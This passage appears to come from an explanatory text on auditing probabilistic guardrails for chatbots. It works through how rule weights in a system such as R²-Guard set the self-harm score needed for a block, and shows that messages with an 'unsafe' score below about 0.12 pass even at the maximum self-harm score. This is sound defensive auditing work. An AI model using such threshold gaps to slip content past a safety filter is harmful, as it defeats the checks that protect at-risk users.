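When the system makes a mistake, the recorded estimates still help an auditor see whether to repair a detector, a rule or the threshold. An operator who wants to change a rule can test the new version on a month of stored estimates and see exactly which past verdicts would change, without rerunning the networks. For PL-Guard, this covers the recommendation but not the chatbot's final answer, which may not follow it.

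The rules also determine the scores at which each detector needs to be accurate. In the R²-Guard example, when the "unsafe" score is 0.48, a self-harm score of about 0.09 is enough for a block. When the "unsafe" score is 0.2, the self-harm score has to reach 0.87. Testing the self-harm detector only at the usual threshold of 0.5 would check the wrong point in both cases.

The auditor can find a serious fault before testing any detector. A rule with a weight of 2 can multiply the odds by at most 7.39, so a message with an "unsafe" score below about 0.12 passes even when the self-harm detector gives its maximum score. Raising the weight to 4 would lower that limit to about 0.02 but would also block more people like the nurse.
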